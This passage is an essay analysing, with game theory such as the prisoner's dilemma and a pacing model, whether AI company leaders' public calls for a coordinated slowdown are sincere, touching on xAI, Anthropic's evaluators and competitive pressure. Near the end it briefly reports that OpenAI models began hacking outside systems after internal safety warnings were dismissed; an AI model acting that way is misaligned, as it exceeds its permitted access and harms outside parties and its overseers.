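Axios called the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing no matter what the other does. Promises to slow down are then useless unless someone can enforce them. The prospects are better in Fudenberg and Koh's middle case, where each firm would gladly slow down if it expected the other to. There, even a nonbinding public statement might change what firms expect.

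But a firm that plans to race would make the same statement. It profits when its rivals slow down, so it wants them to believe a slowdown is coming. Altman's, Hassabis's and Musk's endorsements are therefore weak evidence of what each would do.

Musk risked the least. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the leader waits while the firm that is behind races until it catches up. Virginia's lawsuit described xAI's Grok as a "lagging" product. If that was right, a slowdown would have given xAI time to catch up, so Musk could sincerely support one without changing his plans.

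Anthropic gave up more by admitting evaluators, since they may find something embarrassing. Amodei writes that it has often sacrificed revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also describes how good practices can spread without an agreement. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says this almost always makes those companies more interested in the practice. That might work for admitting evaluators, which doesn't slow a company down much. It is less likely to work for a slowdown, and Amodei concedes that Anthropic's position near the front speeds up the field.

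The leaders' request for coordination is also some evidence of how they see the danger. If they thought it was as high as in the model's last case, the leading firm would slow down by itself. They may think the risk is in the middle range, where each firm needs assurance that the others will slow down too. Or they may think it is low and simply hope their rivals will slow down.

Competitive pressure could explain why a company trains models faster than it would like, but it explains less well why a company leaves faults it could easily have fixed. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The executives could have acted on those warnings without an agreement with Google or China.

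The evidence for a trap would be more convincing if a company slowed down once it could verify that its rivals had. By early December nobody could test this, because the companies had not agreed on a speed and most were not known to have evaluators in place to measure it.
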